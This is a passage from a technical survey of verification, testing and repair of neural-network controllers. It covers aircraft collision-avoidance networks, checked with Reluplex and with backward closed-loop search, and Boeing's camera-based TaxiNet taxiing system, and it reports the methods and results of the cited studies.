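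The Reluplex tool searches for an input that breaks the property. Each neuron in these networks is a ReLU, which computes a weighted sum and outputs it if positive, or zero otherwise. If we knew which case applied to each neuron, the network would reduce to linear equations, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, could determine whether such an input exists. However, 300 neurons have 2^300 combinations of cases, far too many to try.

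Reluplex avoids splitting most neurons into two cases, active and inactive, by treating the sum that enters a neuron and the value that leaves it as separate variables that may temporarily disagree. For example, a network might have one input x, two neurons that compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and an output that adds their results. To find out whether any x between 0 and 1 gives an output of at least 0.5, Reluplex starts with every variable at zero and raises the output to 0.5. To keep the addition correct, it also raises the first neuron's output to 0.5, although that neuron's incoming sum is still zero. It then repairs the mismatch by raising the sum to 0.5, which forces x to be 0.5. The second neuron now receives −0.5 and correctly outputs 0, so Reluplex has found the solution x = 0.5 without splitting either neuron into cases.

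If a neuron still causes trouble after five repairs, Reluplex tries its two cases separately. Each guess narrows the possible ranges of other variables, and splitting about 10% of the neurons often settled all the rest. If every branch ends in a contradiction, no violating input exists, and the property holds for all the infinitely many inputs it covers. These are five of the ten results:

| Property | Networks checked | Result |
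|---|---|---|
| Intruder ahead and approaching (φ3): never "clear of conflict" | 42 | holds on all |
| Intruder distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | holds on 41, no answer in time on 4 |
| Intruder distant and much slower: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | holds on 1, violated on 35 |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | no answer in time |
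| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | violated |

The 35 networks that rated "clear of conflict" worst have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory. Katz, Barrett and colleagues decided that this was acceptable, so the property was at fault. The violation in the last row exposed an input for which the network's output differed from the lookup table, and they planned to retrain the network. The proofs for the 41 networks in the second row took about 110 hours of computation. Because Reluplex uses rounded floating-point arithmetic for speed, its proofs are not strictly guaranteed to be correct. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the method to convolutional networks, which usually process images.

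### Why these properties do not prevent collisions

The requirement that matters is that the aircraft never come within 500 ft of each other at the same altitude. Aviation engineers call such an event a near mid-air collision, and "collision" below means this. As a formula, with no time limit on "always":

```
G ( distance ≥ 500 or time to loss of vertical separation > 0 )
```

Checking this formula requires a model of how the aircraft move. The formula also covers a whole encounter, which lasts a minute or more, and the system evaluates a network every second during that time.

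A network can satisfy φ3 and still fail to prevent a collision. The property applies only when the aircraft carrying the system (the own aircraft) flies at 980 ft/s or more and the intruder at 960 ft/s or more, so they close at over 1,900 ft/s. From 1,800 ft apart, they are within 500 ft of each other in less than 0.7 s. A strong turn moves the own aircraft about 12 ft sideways in that time. If both are at the same altitude, only an earlier advisory could have prevented the collision.

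Extending φ3 to greater distances would not solve the problem. A network that switched its advice between left and right every second would satisfy "always advise a turn", but the aircraft would fly almost straight ahead.

### Working backwards from every collision

Bak and Tran check the whole closed loop. They first change the system slightly by rounding positions, headings and speeds to a grid before a network runs. All states in one grid cell then produce the same advisory, which can be found by running the network once. They therefore do not need to analyse the network's weights, and the method works for networks of any size or type.

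They then search backwards in time. The system switches on when the aircraft are 60,760 ft (ten nautical miles) apart, and most encounters that begin there never come near a collision. A search that begins with the collisions only has to follow encounters that could end in one:

1. Cover all possible collisions with grid cells. Only relative positions matter, so the intruder can always be at the origin, flying east.
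2. Take one cell and one possible last advisory, and compute where the aircraft must have been a second earlier. For a fixed turn rate the equations of motion are linear, so the result is exact.
3. Find the grid cells that this earlier set touches. Run the networks that could have been active on each one, and discard the cells where they output a different advisory from the one assumed.
4. Repeat from step 2 with the remaining cells. If none remain, the collisions in the starting cell cannot happen. If a remaining cell lies entirely beyond 60,760 ft, some encounter begins out of range and ends in a collision.

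With a grid of 500 ft, 100 ft/s and 1.5°, step 1 divides position into 4 cells, the own aircraft's speed into 11, the intruder's speed into 12 and heading into 240. Multiplying these by the five possible last advisories and the two vertical cases (level or converging) gives 1,267,200 starting partitions.

A collision found this way occurs in the rounded system, so Bak and Tran check it by simulating the original, unrounded system from the same starting point. If a collision occurs there too, the counterexample is real. Otherwise, they halve one of the grid spacings and search again.

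The procedure is provably sound, which means that if it reports "safe" for every partition, the rounded system has no path from a permitted start to a collision. It is also provably complete, which means that continued refinement will eventually either prove the rounded system safe or produce a real collision in the original. Completeness holds mainly because the starting point of a real collision is normally close to others from which the aircraft receive the same advisories and also collide. Once the cells are small enough, one of them fits entirely inside this group of starting points.

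Neither theorem implies that the original networks are safe. A proof would apply only to an aircraft that flies with the rounding step installed. Bak and Tran think certifiers might like the rounded controller because it behaves like a large lookup table.

The analysis assumes that the intruder flies straight at constant speed, that the own aircraft also keeps its speed and follows every advisory exactly and at once, and that the sensors are perfect. These favourable assumptions strengthen a counterexample, since neither a noisy sensor nor an unpredictable intruder can have caused the collision, but they weaken a proof. The analysis also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft closing at 2,000 ft/s can cross the 1,000-ft-wide collision zone between two checks, so a proof does not strictly rule out such a pass. Bak and Tran say that existing techniques could extend the method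 to continuous time.

### Steering into the intruder's path

The attempt to prove safety for all speeds failed. On a server with 128 virtual processors, the search usually took less than a minute to find a collision that the original networks also produced.

In one case, the own aircraft flies at 140 ft/s and an intruder approaches from ahead and to the left at 1,113 ft/s. The system advises a right turn as soon as the intruder is in range, and the two still collide. The problem seems to be the direction of the turn, which takes the own aircraft along the intruder's line of flight instead of off it. By a rough calculation from the published trace, a left turn at the same rate would have left a gap of about 3,000 ft. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might prevent the collision, but the own aircraft already has enough time to get away, since it flies nearly 8,000 ft in the 56 seconds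 available.

The other case is a tail chase, and it is worse because the system causes the collision. The own aircraft flies at about 114 ft/s, and the intruder comes from behind at about 1,100 ft/s. Given their starting positions and speeds, they would pass about 4,250 ft apart if neither turned. The system advises no turn for seven seconds. Then, with the intruder still more than 54,000 ft away, it advises a right turn and keeps the aircraft turning right for 54 seconds, into the intruder's path, until the two are 254 ft apart.

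Bak and Tran point out that a common measure of such systems can hide this kind of failure. Developers simulate many encounters with and without the system and compare the number of collisions. A system that prevents many collisions and causes a few still gets a good score.

These speeds are unusual. An intruder at 1,100 ft/s flies at about the speed of sound at sea level, faster than airliners cruise. But the designers trained the networks on ranges that include these speeds, so the system should be able to handle them.

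Since many of the failures combined a slow own aircraft with a fast intruder, Bak and Tran next tried to prove safety for a fast own aircraft. They limited its speed to 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s and used a finer grid, and the search cleared all 3.7 million partitions in about 32 minutes. This proves the rounded system safe at those speeds, under the assumptions above. Few unmanned aircraft fly that fast, so the proof is more useful as a demonstration of the method than as a guarantee for operators.

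The limit is also close to a real failure. A search between 950 and 1,000 ft/s found a collision in the original system at an own speed of 964 ft/s. The aircraft are 498.5 ft apart when they reach the same altitude, which is 1.5 ft closer than the requirement allows.

Restricting the intruder to low speeds did not produce a proof either. In one counterexample, the intruder flies at only 390 ft/s and the encounter lasts 159 seconds. The trace suggests that the cause is how the network's input encodes the intruder's direction. Shortly before the collision, the intruder passes directly behind the own aircraft, and the angle that encodes its direction jumps from −180° to 180°, though the physical situation has hardly changed. At the same step, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right. Horizontal CAS, a simpler research system of the same kind, avoids the jump by using Cartesian coordinates.

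### What random simulation would have found

Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen had simulated 1.5 million encounters to estimate the collision risk of their networks. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of the same size for aircraft at the same altitude and another 100 for aircraft converging vertically. They used their own ideal assumptions and drew starting states uniformly from the whole operating range.

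At the same altitude, a batch contained 17.07 collisions on average, or one in about 88,000 encounters. For aircraft converging vertically the average was 0.07, or one in about 21 million, so a developer who ran one batch would probably have seen none. The random runs also missed the more extreme cases:

| Most extreme collision found | 150 million random runs | Backward search |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest own aircraft, same altitude | 452.3 ft/s | 881.6 ft/s |
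| Slowest intruder, same altitude | 927.6 ft/s | 390.1 ft/s |
| Fastest own aircraft, converging vertically | 343.0 ft/s | 964.1 ft/s |

In the same-altitude collisions, the own aircraft's mean speed was 133.4 ft/s and the intruder's was 997.8 ft/s, so the dangerous combination is a slow own aircraft and a fast intruder. One sentence in the paper reverses the two, but the means printed beside it show that this is a mistake.

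Uniform random sampling is a weak baseline. Bak and Tran did not report trying the guided searches that work on gearboxes and magnets, which might have found more of these cases. However, no such search could have produced the proof for fast own aircraft.

### The table, the networks and the fielded system

The tail chase is a fault in early prototype networks, not evidence that a system in service steers into other aircraft. According to Katz, Moss and colleagues, the version of ACAS X that regulators have accepted uses the numeric table. It interpolates between entries, weights them by the probability of each possible state to allow for sensor error, and adds penalties during flight for conditions such as low altitude. They mention neural compression only as recent research. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues are still working on how to make neural compression certifiable in *On the Applicability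 of Safety Nets* (2026).

It is also unclear whether the compression caused the tail chase. Bak and Tran tested the networks, and the table might give the same advisories in the same encounter. Tables can also be wrong. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) cites earlier work that showed the original ACAS X proposal was unsafe.

The Safety Nets that Christensen and colleagues propose combine a network with a small lookup table of the inputs on which the network is known to be wrong. In their best designs, the network reproduces at least 97% of the original table and the lookup table corrects the rest, so the combination matches the original at every grid point. For a simplified horizontal system, the combination is almost a thousand times smaller than the original table. But the specification is agreement with the original table, which is again a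 property of single evaluations, so even a perfect Safety Net will steer an aircraft into an intruder's path if the original table does.

A property of a single network evaluation can imply safety if it is derived from a proof about the aircraft's motion. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* uses this approach for vertical advisories. A theorem prover first establishes which advisories are safe in each state, with no time limit. A second tool then only has to check that the network always picks one of them. This check doesn't involve the equations of motion, but somebody must first find a set of safe advisories and prove it correct.

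### Closed-loop verification tools in 2025 and 2026

Bak and Tran's method suits a controller with a few inputs and simple motion. More general tools run reachability analysis forwards from a set of initial states. At each step, they enclose the network's possible outputs and then the plant's next states. These enclosures are larger than the true sets, and the excess builds up with every step. ARCH-COMP has a separate category for such tools.

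Progress has been slow. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2025) report that five tools attempted 12 benchmarks, and that the returning tools verified only one more case than in 2024. A year later, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) found in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* that the verdicts of the four returning tools were essentially unchanged. The clearest gain was in speed, with JuliaReach cutting its time for a double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14. None of the networks has more than a thousand neurons.

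The tools work well on small problems. In the cruise-control benchmark, one car is following another at about 30 m/s when the front car starts to brake, and the gap must stay above 10 m plus the distance the following car travels in 1.4 seconds. Each of the four tools proved this in under four seconds. But the proof covers only the next five seconds, initial gaps of 79 to 100 m, and speeds that vary by 0.2 m/s.

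Larger sets of initial states make verification harder. For a small drone that must climb to a set height and stay there, one tool needed 33 seconds and another 58 minutes. JuliaReach succeeded only when the initial ranges were a hundred times smaller. No tool has solved the spacecraft-docking benchmark, in which the speed limit depends on the distance to the other craft, although simulations suggest that the controller obeys the limit.

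The competition also includes a vertical version of the collision-avoidance problem, with nine networks of 100 neurons each. Two tools had to use custom algorithms because they do not support switching between networks. The requirement covers every acceleration the pilot might choose, but the tools checked only one fixed rule for choosing it at a time. Assuming the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, the tools proved the requirement for initial descent rates of 19.5 and 22.5 ft/s and found violations at 25.5 and 28.5 ft/s. Assuming the pilot always makes the worst choice, they proved it only at 19.5 ft/s.

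Those violations are not collisions, because the formula covers only the first ten seconds, when the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from overlapping horizontally. It requires their altitudes to differ by more than 100 ft throughout that period. This is much easier to check than the full requirement, but an encounter can violate it and still end safely, and it does not cover the moment when the aircraft meet.

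The verdict can also depend on details of the control loop outside the network. In the single-pendulum benchmark, the controller normally updates its output every 0.05 s. The tool immrax models the same network with continuous updates and found a violation, while the other tools that solved the benchmark proved that the controller meets its requirement.

The controllers in this competition receive at most 12 numbers as input, whereas a network that steers by camera receives thousands of pixels. A proof about such a network also needs a model of how the image depends on the vehicle's position.

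## Testing, diagnosing and retraining Boeing's taxiing network

TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing system that uses a camera to steer an aircraft along the centreline of a runway. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) used one formula to test TaxiNet, trace its failures and judge retrained versions. Their study thus tests whether a single specification can serve several stages of design. The results are now several years old and come from a simple prototype that Boeing did not intend to deploy.

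The camera sits on the right wing and faces forward. From each image, a neural network estimates the aircraft's offset from the centreline and its heading error, the angle between its nose and the centreline. A handwritten rule turns the two estimates into a steering command. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, who later studied the same system, give the rule as

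```
turn rate = tan( −0.74 · offset − 0.44 · heading error )
```

If the aircraft is rolling parallel to the centreline but 2 m to one side, and the network estimates the offset as zero, the rule commands no turn. The aircraft stays 2 m off the centreline for as long as the network repeats this error.

Boeing gave the Berkeley researchers the network without describing its training images, so they did not know in advance what gaps the images had. After getting their first results, they learned the details, trained their own version of the network and repeated the experiments. The findings were qualitatively the same, and the published numbers come from the repeated experiments.

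### From 1.5 metres to a formula

Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft always stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. Fremont and colleagues wrote it in Metric Temporal Logic. In the notation used so far, it is the first of these two formulas:

```
G ( |offset| ≤ 1.5 )
F[0,10] G ( |offset| ≤ 1.5 )
```

They also wanted to start the aircraft up to 8 m from the centreline to see whether it could recover. Every such run would violate the first formula at time zero. Under the second formula, the aircraft has ten seconds to get within 1.5 m of the centreline and must then stay there until the simulation ends at 30 s. An aircraft that gets there early and stays is still there at 10 s, so the robustness value is 1.5 m minus the largest offset between 10 s and 30 s.

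Nothing that happens in the first ten seconds can violate the weaker formula, so an aircraft could roll off the runway and still satisfy it by coming back in time. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) distinguishes the functional objective of such a system, keeping offset and heading within bounds, from its safety objective, not leaving the side of the runway. An aircraft 3 m from the centreline fails the first but not necessarily the second. Fremont and colleagues counted runway departures separately, and that count is the better measure of danger.

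### An environment written as a program

They ran the tests with VerifAI, a toolkit that Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019) present in *VERIFAI*. The user supplies a formula, a model of the environment and a simulator containing the whole system. VerifAI picks an environment, runs the simulation, computes the robustness value and records the environment and the value in a table. It can choose environments at random or use earlier robustness values to guide the search.

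The search varies things that people can name, such as the position of a car, and the simulator generates the pixels. In one of Dreossi and colleagues' driving tests, the search found that the network missed traffic cones when the disabled car behind them was orange. The self-driving car changed lanes too late and hit the disabled car. The formula only required the self-driving car to keep its distance from the cones and not to overshoot while changing lanes.

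Users can write the environment model in Scenic, a programming language that Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) describe in *Scenic*. A Scenic program defines a probability distribution over scenes, and each execution produces one concrete scene. A designer can write "a car somewhere on the road" and narrow it to "a badly parked car" by adding constraints. For TaxiNet, the program had six parameters:

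| Parameter | Values |
|---|---|
| Time of day | 6 am to 6 pm |
| Clouds | one of six types, from clear to stormy |
| Rain | none in two thirds of runs; otherwise 25–100%, with suitable clouds only |
| Starting point along the runway | 0 to 2,000 m |
| Starting offset | up to 8 m left or right |
| Starting heading | up to 30° off the centreline |

Fremont and colleagues chose the starting ranges so that the aircraft could always reach the centreline within ten seconds. The counterexamples therefore did not come from impossible starting conditions, whereas some of those for the levitating magnet may have come from inputs that no controller could follow. They initially included tyre marks on the runway, but dropped them when experiments showed that the marks had almost no effect.

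### What went wrong, and when

Random sampling was enough to find violations. In more than 4,000 runs, the aircraft satisfied the formula in only 55.2% and left the runway in 9.1%. In most violations, therefore, the aircraft stayed on the runway but tracked poorly.

To find out why, Fremont and colleagues plotted the robustness value against each parameter. TaxiNet worked well in the late morning and consistently failed in the early morning, when the light was dim. It also failed between about 1,350 and 1,500 m along the runway, with robustness values around −30, which means the aircraft ended up more than 30 m from the centreline. On the airport map, another runway crosses at about 1,450 m, and in the simulated images the crossing hides both the centreline and the edge markings.

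The effect of clouds was harder to explain. At 8 am, TaxiNet did much worse under dark stratus clouds than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it did worse under the clear sky. Brightness could not be the cause of the afternoon failures, because TaxiNet did very well at noon. When the researchers compared images from different times, they noticed that the aircraft's shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon, though it is much fainter under clouds.

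They tested this idea with a new Scenic program that fixed the aircraft's position, removed the clouds and varied only the time of day. They ran it once with shadows on in the simulator and once with them off. Performance fluctuated strongly through the afternoon with shadows on, but the fluctuations disappeared when shadows were turned off.

The formula gave every run a score, which made the plots possible. But no parameter in the environment program described shadows, so an automatic analysis of the table could at best have identified clear afternoons. A person had to look at the pictures, suspect the shadow and design an experiment that isolated it.

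As the last diagnostic step, Fremont and colleagues looked for the faulty component by replacing the network's estimates with the true offset and heading from the simulator and rerunning the counterexamples. The aircraft satisfied the formula every time, so the steering rule was adequate and the network's estimates had caused the failures.

An engineer cannot learn from the swap how accurate the estimates have to be. Chakraborty and colleagues found that the size of the network's error is a poor predictor of whether the aircraft stays on the runway. The aircraft recovered from large errors at some positions, but at others small errors grew until it left the runway. An engineer who retrains the network on the images with the largest errors may therefore be choosing the wrong images.

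### Three retrained networks

Fremont and colleagues reused the environment program to generate images for retraining. For each image, they sampled a scene, took one picture and labelled it with the true offset and heading. They used the same number of images and the same training settings as for the original network.

| Network | Training images | Runs that satisfied the formula | Runs that left the runway |
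|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Boeing's selection | 55% | 9.1% |
| Generic | random scenes from the environment program | 82% | 3.9% |
| Halton | scenes spread evenly over the parameter ranges | 83% | 0.6% |
| Specialised | more scenes from the start of the runway and the crossing | 86% | 0.5% |

Retraining on generic images was enough to remove the dependence on time of day and clouds, but the crossing remained a problem. The specialised network was trained with half its images from the stretch between 1,200 and 1,600 m, up from a fifth. With this network, the aircraft rarely left the runway at the crossing, though it still typically strayed several metres from the centreline there. Over the rest of the runway, it did worse than with the generic and Halton networks.

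With about 4,000 runs, sampling error is roughly one percentage point, so it could explain the difference between 82% and 83%. The drop in departures from 3.9% to 0.6% is far too large for that, although training the same network again from a different random start might also change the figures.

Retraining rewarded only accurate estimates of offset and heading, and the formula was used afterwards to judge the result. The same environment program produced both the new training images and the test runs, so much of the gain probably came from matching the training conditions to the test conditions. That is sensible if the program describes real operation well, but the test cannot show whether it does. Fremont and colleagues say that a 14% failure rate is clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system.

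### Why targeted images made the network worse

The next step is to train on the remaining failures, which VerifAI can find automatically. Its cross-entropy sampler started from the original environment program and shifted the distribution towards the generic network's failures. After about 1,200 runs, it had put about 79% of the probability on the stretch from 1,400 to 1,600 m and 16% on the 200 m before it, close to what the researchers had picked by hand.

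Fremont and colleagues then took the generic network, enlarged its training set by 20% and trained it further. They compared three sources for the extra images:

| Extra images | Runs that satisfied the formula |
|---|---|
| None (the generic network) | 82% |
| More generic scenes | 85% |
| Scenes from the failure distribution that the sampler learned | 82% |
| Scenes near the crossing only | 73% |

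Further training on images of the known failure therefore lowered the network's performance by nine percentage points, while the same number of ordinary images raised it by three. An excess of crossings in the training set cannot explain why this network reached only 73% when the specialised network reached 86%. Calculated from the published distributions, the share of images from the 200 m around the crossing was about a quarter for both networks. They differed in two other ways. The specialised network learned from a fresh set of images, whereas the 73% network was an existing one that received further training, and the specialised set also included more scenes from the start of the runway. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

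Targeted images have worked in other cases. Fremont, Kim and colleagues trained a network to detect cars in street scenes and found it weak on overlapping cars. When they replaced 5% of its 5,000 training images with images of overlapping cars, its precision (the share of reported cars that were really there) rose from 62.8% to 68.9% on scenes with overlapping cars and stayed at about 73% on ordinary scenes.

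They also investigated a single picture in which another network had mistaken one car for three. By varying one feature of the scene at a time, they traced the error mainly to the car's closeness and the viewing angle. They then tried different replacements for 10% of the training images. Varied scenes of close cars raised precision from 82.9% to 87.4%, close cars at a shallow angle raised it only to 84.0%, and cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the failing picture lowered it to 78.7%. The TaxiNet results follow the same order, with the narrowest extra data doing the most harm. In the car experiments, the researchers scored the network only on images and did not test whether a car using the improved network would drive more safely.

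Chakraborty and colleagues retrained TaxiNet on its original training data plus images from positions that lead off the runway, with enough copies of those images to influence the network. This shrank the estimated set of unsafe starting conditions by 20%. On a runway at another airport, however, the retrained network did worse than the original in one region, and in some runs it still steered the aircraft off the runway where another runway merged from the right.

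*Repairing neural network-based control policies with safety preservation* (Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2025) explains why repairs have side effects. The same weights produce all of a network's behaviour, so changing them to correct its output in one situation also alters its output in others. Machine-learning researchers call the loss of earlier abilities catastrophic forgetting.

### Repairing the control signal automatically

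TaxiNet is easy to retrain in one respect, because the simulator supplies the correct answer for every image. No such answer is available for a network that directly outputs an acceleration, because several accelerations may be acceptable at any moment and the choice that caused a violation may have come seconds earlier.

AutoRepair, which Lyu, Song and colleagues (2023) introduce in *AUTOREPAIR*, uses the formula to construct the missing answers:

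1. Simulate the system many times and keep the runs with a negative robustness value.
2. Find the part of each run that causes the violation, such as the seconds in which the gap to the car in front is too short.
3. Search for a patch, a replacement for the controller's output that begins no later than the violation. Six numbers describe it: a start time, an end time and four values in between. A genetic algorithm looks for patches that make the robustness value positive and change the original output as little as possible.
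4. Rerun the system with the patch, and repeat if another violation appears.
5. Add the repaired runs to the training data and retrain the network.

For example, if a cruise control brakes too late, the patch makes it brake earlier. The two aims in step 3 conflict, so the search returns several patches. Lyu and colleagues compared three ways of choosing one: the patch that satisfies the formula by the smallest margin, the one that changes the output least, and a random one that satisfies the formula. The table shows the share of 1,000 test runs that were safe, for two controllers on each of three systems.

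| Controller | Before repair | Smallest margin | Smallest change | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control 1 | 97.4% | 76.0% | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| Cruise control 2 | 84.1% | 96.7% | 81.9% | 72.3% |
| Fuel control 1 | 85.4% | 83.7% | 96.3% | 99.6% |
| Fuel control 2 | 85.5% | 91.9% | 81.5% | 90.3% |
| Water tank 1 | 84.0% | 85.8% | 85.9% | 92.5% |
| Water tank 2 | 97.7% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 98.1% |

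AutoRepair is effective, as Lyu and colleagues conclude, if one takes the best result in each row. But each of the three ways of choosing made two of the six controllers less safe, and one cruise control's failure rate rose from 2.6% of runs to 24%. Every patched run satisfies the formula, but retraining doesn't guarantee that the network will reproduce the patches or keep its other behaviour unchanged. An engineer can limit the damage by trying all three and keeping the one that does best on the retraining runs, which also did best on the test runs for all six controllers. The search also takes a lot of computing time, about 12 days in total to repair 1,800 unsafe runs of the second cruise control.

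### Repairs that protect what already works

Lu and colleagues' method, ISAR, treats preservation as a constraint. It divides the possible starting states into regions and runs a verifier on each one. Regions that pass are protected. It then samples 100 starting states per region and uses simulated annealing, as in falsification, except that the random changes apply to the network's weights instead of the test inputs. The search tries to maximise

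```
average ρ over failing starts + λ · average log(ρ) over protected starts
```

where λ sets the weight of the second term. The logarithm plunges as a protected run's margin approaches zero, which pushes the search away from changes that would break it. ISAR also rejects outright any change that makes a protected sample violate the formula. At the end, the verifier checks all the regions again.

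ISAR repaired 81.4% of the failed regions on an underwater vehicle and 23.5% on the mountain car, a standard exercise in which a weak car must build momentum to climb a hill. It was the only method compared that kept every verified region on both systems. A region counts as repaired when none of its 100 samples fails, which is weaker than a proof. The protection of verified regions also relies on samples until the final check, so a protected region could fail that check, though Lu and colleagues did not see this happen.

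A more radical solution leaves the network unchanged and corrects its output only where a proof fails. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) do this in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*. Their tool, ReachECO, works on controllers that round their inputs, which divides the state space into finitely many cells with one action each. Bak and Tran's rounding step gave the collision-avoidance networks the same structure.

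ReachECO computes the reachable states step by step. When they touch the unsafe set, it searches for a different action in the cell that led there. Often there is none, because a car that is already too close and too fast will crash even under full braking. ReachECO then goes back one step and searches for an action that keeps the car safe for two steps, then three, and so on. A solver combines all the required changes so that each cell still has a single action, and the reachability analysis resumes. If ReachECO returns a controller, it has proved that the controller is safe under the model for at least the chosen number of steps. If it cannot find a repair, it returns "unknown".

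Kresse and colleagues tested it with five trained controllers on a cruise control task, in which a car follows another that drives at constant speed. Some methods received the exact set of states from which a crash is unavoidable, and others received only the information that a crash is unsafe.

| Method | Knew the unavoidable crashes | Proved safe | Outputs changed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
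| ReachECO | yes | yes | 8.2% | 2 s |
| Fine-tuning the same kind of controller | yes | yes | 96.9% | 25 s |
| Fine-tuning a conventional network | yes | yes | 47.8% | 1,760 s |
| ReachECO | no | yes | 12.6% | 19 s |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward based on the formula (STLGym) | no | no | 41.4% | 47 s |

The result in the fourth row also relied on some human knowledge, because Kresse and colleagues told ReachECO to try only full braking as a correction. Searching over 11 possible actions would have taken too long. ReachECO also repaired and verified controllers for the spacecraft-docking task that no tool in the verification competition has solved, although it used its own rounded controllers instead of the competition's network. It changed at most 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total.

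In another experiment, a controller for a small car showed no unsafe behaviour in 1,000 simulated runs, but the attempt to prove it safe failed. ReachECO made the proof succeed by changing 39 cells. These changes may have removed rare failures that the simulations missed, or may only have compensated for the excess in the computed sets.

Kresse and colleagues used three test systems, each with only a few state variables, and they name higher-dimensional systems as the most important challenge. Their patch identifies a cell by comparing each input with fixed thresholds. This is practical when the inputs are a gap and a speed, but not when they are the thousands of pixels in a TaxiNet image.

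## Proving properties of the taxiing network, which steers by camera

Boeing's requirement for TaxiNet concerns the aircraft's position, but the network's input is an image. Reachability analysis requires every steering command that the network could give at a given position. The collision-avoidance networks take positions and speeds as inputs, so a tool can compute their possible commands from the weights. For TaxiNet, the tool would also need every image that the camera could take from a given position, in any light and weather, and no formula describes that set.

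Dividing the space of possible images into cells is infeasible. The smallest version of the taxiing network takes an image of 8 × 16 greyscale pixels, and splitting each pixel's range in half would give 2^128 cells, or about 3 × 10^38. Almost all of them would contain images that look nothing like a runway.

Very simple scenes are an exception. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) computes bounds on each pixel from the geometry of the objects in view, for standard control problems such as balancing a pole on a cart. A runway scene with shadows, worn paint and clouds is too complicated for this, so researchers have replaced the camera with something they can analyse.

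### A generated runway in place of the camera

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) to produce the images. In a GAN, a generator learns to make pictures that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. Their generator takes the aircraft's offset and heading error, plus two numbers called latent variables, which represent whatever else changes the picture, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view.

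Katz and colleagues then connected the generator's output to the taxiing network's input. The combined network takes four numbers and estimates the offset and heading error, and the usual rule computes the steering angle from these estimates. Tools for controllers with a few inputs can analyse this combined network.

They wanted to prove that the aircraft stays on the runway, meaning within 10 m of the centreline, and that the controller guides it towards the centre. The method resembles Bak and Tran's:

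1. Divide offsets up to 11 m and heading errors up to 30° into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells.
2. For each cell, bound the steering angle over all states in the cell and all permitted latent values.
3. Use the equations of motion to compute a rectangle that contains every possible next state, and record which cells it touches.
4. For the first property, mark all cells beyond 10 m, then keep marking cells that can lead to a marked one. The cells left unmarked are safe.
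5. For the second property, start with all cells within 10 m and 10°, and follow the recorded links forwards until the set of cells stops changing.

The first proof succeeded for any starting offset on the runway, provided the heading error was reasonably small. It was inconclusive for aircraft pointing outwards near the edge, which probably have too little room to turn back. In the second analysis, the set shrank to a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and then stayed the same, so the guarantee holds indefinitely.

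Step 3 includes states that the aircraft cannot reach. Within a cell, the aircraft that points furthest to the right gets the strongest correction to the left, but the calculation also pairs that heading with the weakest correction. Rounding up to whole cells after every step adds more unreachable states. In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) track how the steering depends on the state and join two control steps into one larger network so that they round less often. This reduced the final region from 661 cells to 240.

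### Steering more than once a second

These proofs assume that the controller updates the steering once a second. More frequent updates should help the aircraft, but they make the proof harder, because the excess grows with each step. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, measured the effect with the same generated runway:

| Steering updates per second | Cells proved safe |
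|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 89% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 100 | 0% |
| Continuous (new method) | 83–84% |

The 0% comes from the method's limits and is not evidence that the aircraft is unsafe. For continuous steering, ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues replaced the network in each cell with a linear formula plus an error margin. A standard reachability tool can then follow the motion without dividing it into control steps.

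However, they estimated the error margins by sampling. When they tried to prove that the margins were wide enough, the verification tools timed out or crashed on about 80% of the cells. In a few of the others, the tools found an output about 5% outside the permitted range. Widening the margins by 10% lowered the share of safe cells only from 84% to 83%, but the 83% figure still depends on margins that are unproved for most cells.

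### Perception as a table of error probabilities

All of this work uses a tiny network and tiny images. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, analysed Boeing's 24-layer network, which takes colour images of 360 × 200 pixels. They did not model the camera or the network's weights. Instead they ran the network on 11,108 images from Boeing and counted its mistakes. For the heading, they used three classes, with "straight" covering errors of up to about 12° either way:

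| True heading | Images | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

A second table does the same for five classes of offset. Păsăreanu and colleagues combined the tables with simplified rules for steering and motion to build a Markov chain, a model that moves between states with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state. When the aircraft is on the centreline and pointing straight ahead, it has a 61% chance of continuing straight, a 27% chance of turning right and a 12% chance of turning left. These figures come from multiplying the probabilities of the possible estimates and adding the products that lead to the same command.

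A program called a probabilistic model checker can then compute the chance that the aircraft ever gets more than 8 m from the centreline or turns more than 35° away from it. The size of the network does not affect this calculation. The answer is a probability instead of a yes or no, and it is correct only if the images are representative of what the camera will record and conditions do not change.

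The chain also draws a new error at every step, independently of the last one. Real errors can persist because a cause such as the afternoon shadow stays in the camera's view, so the chain may understate the danger.

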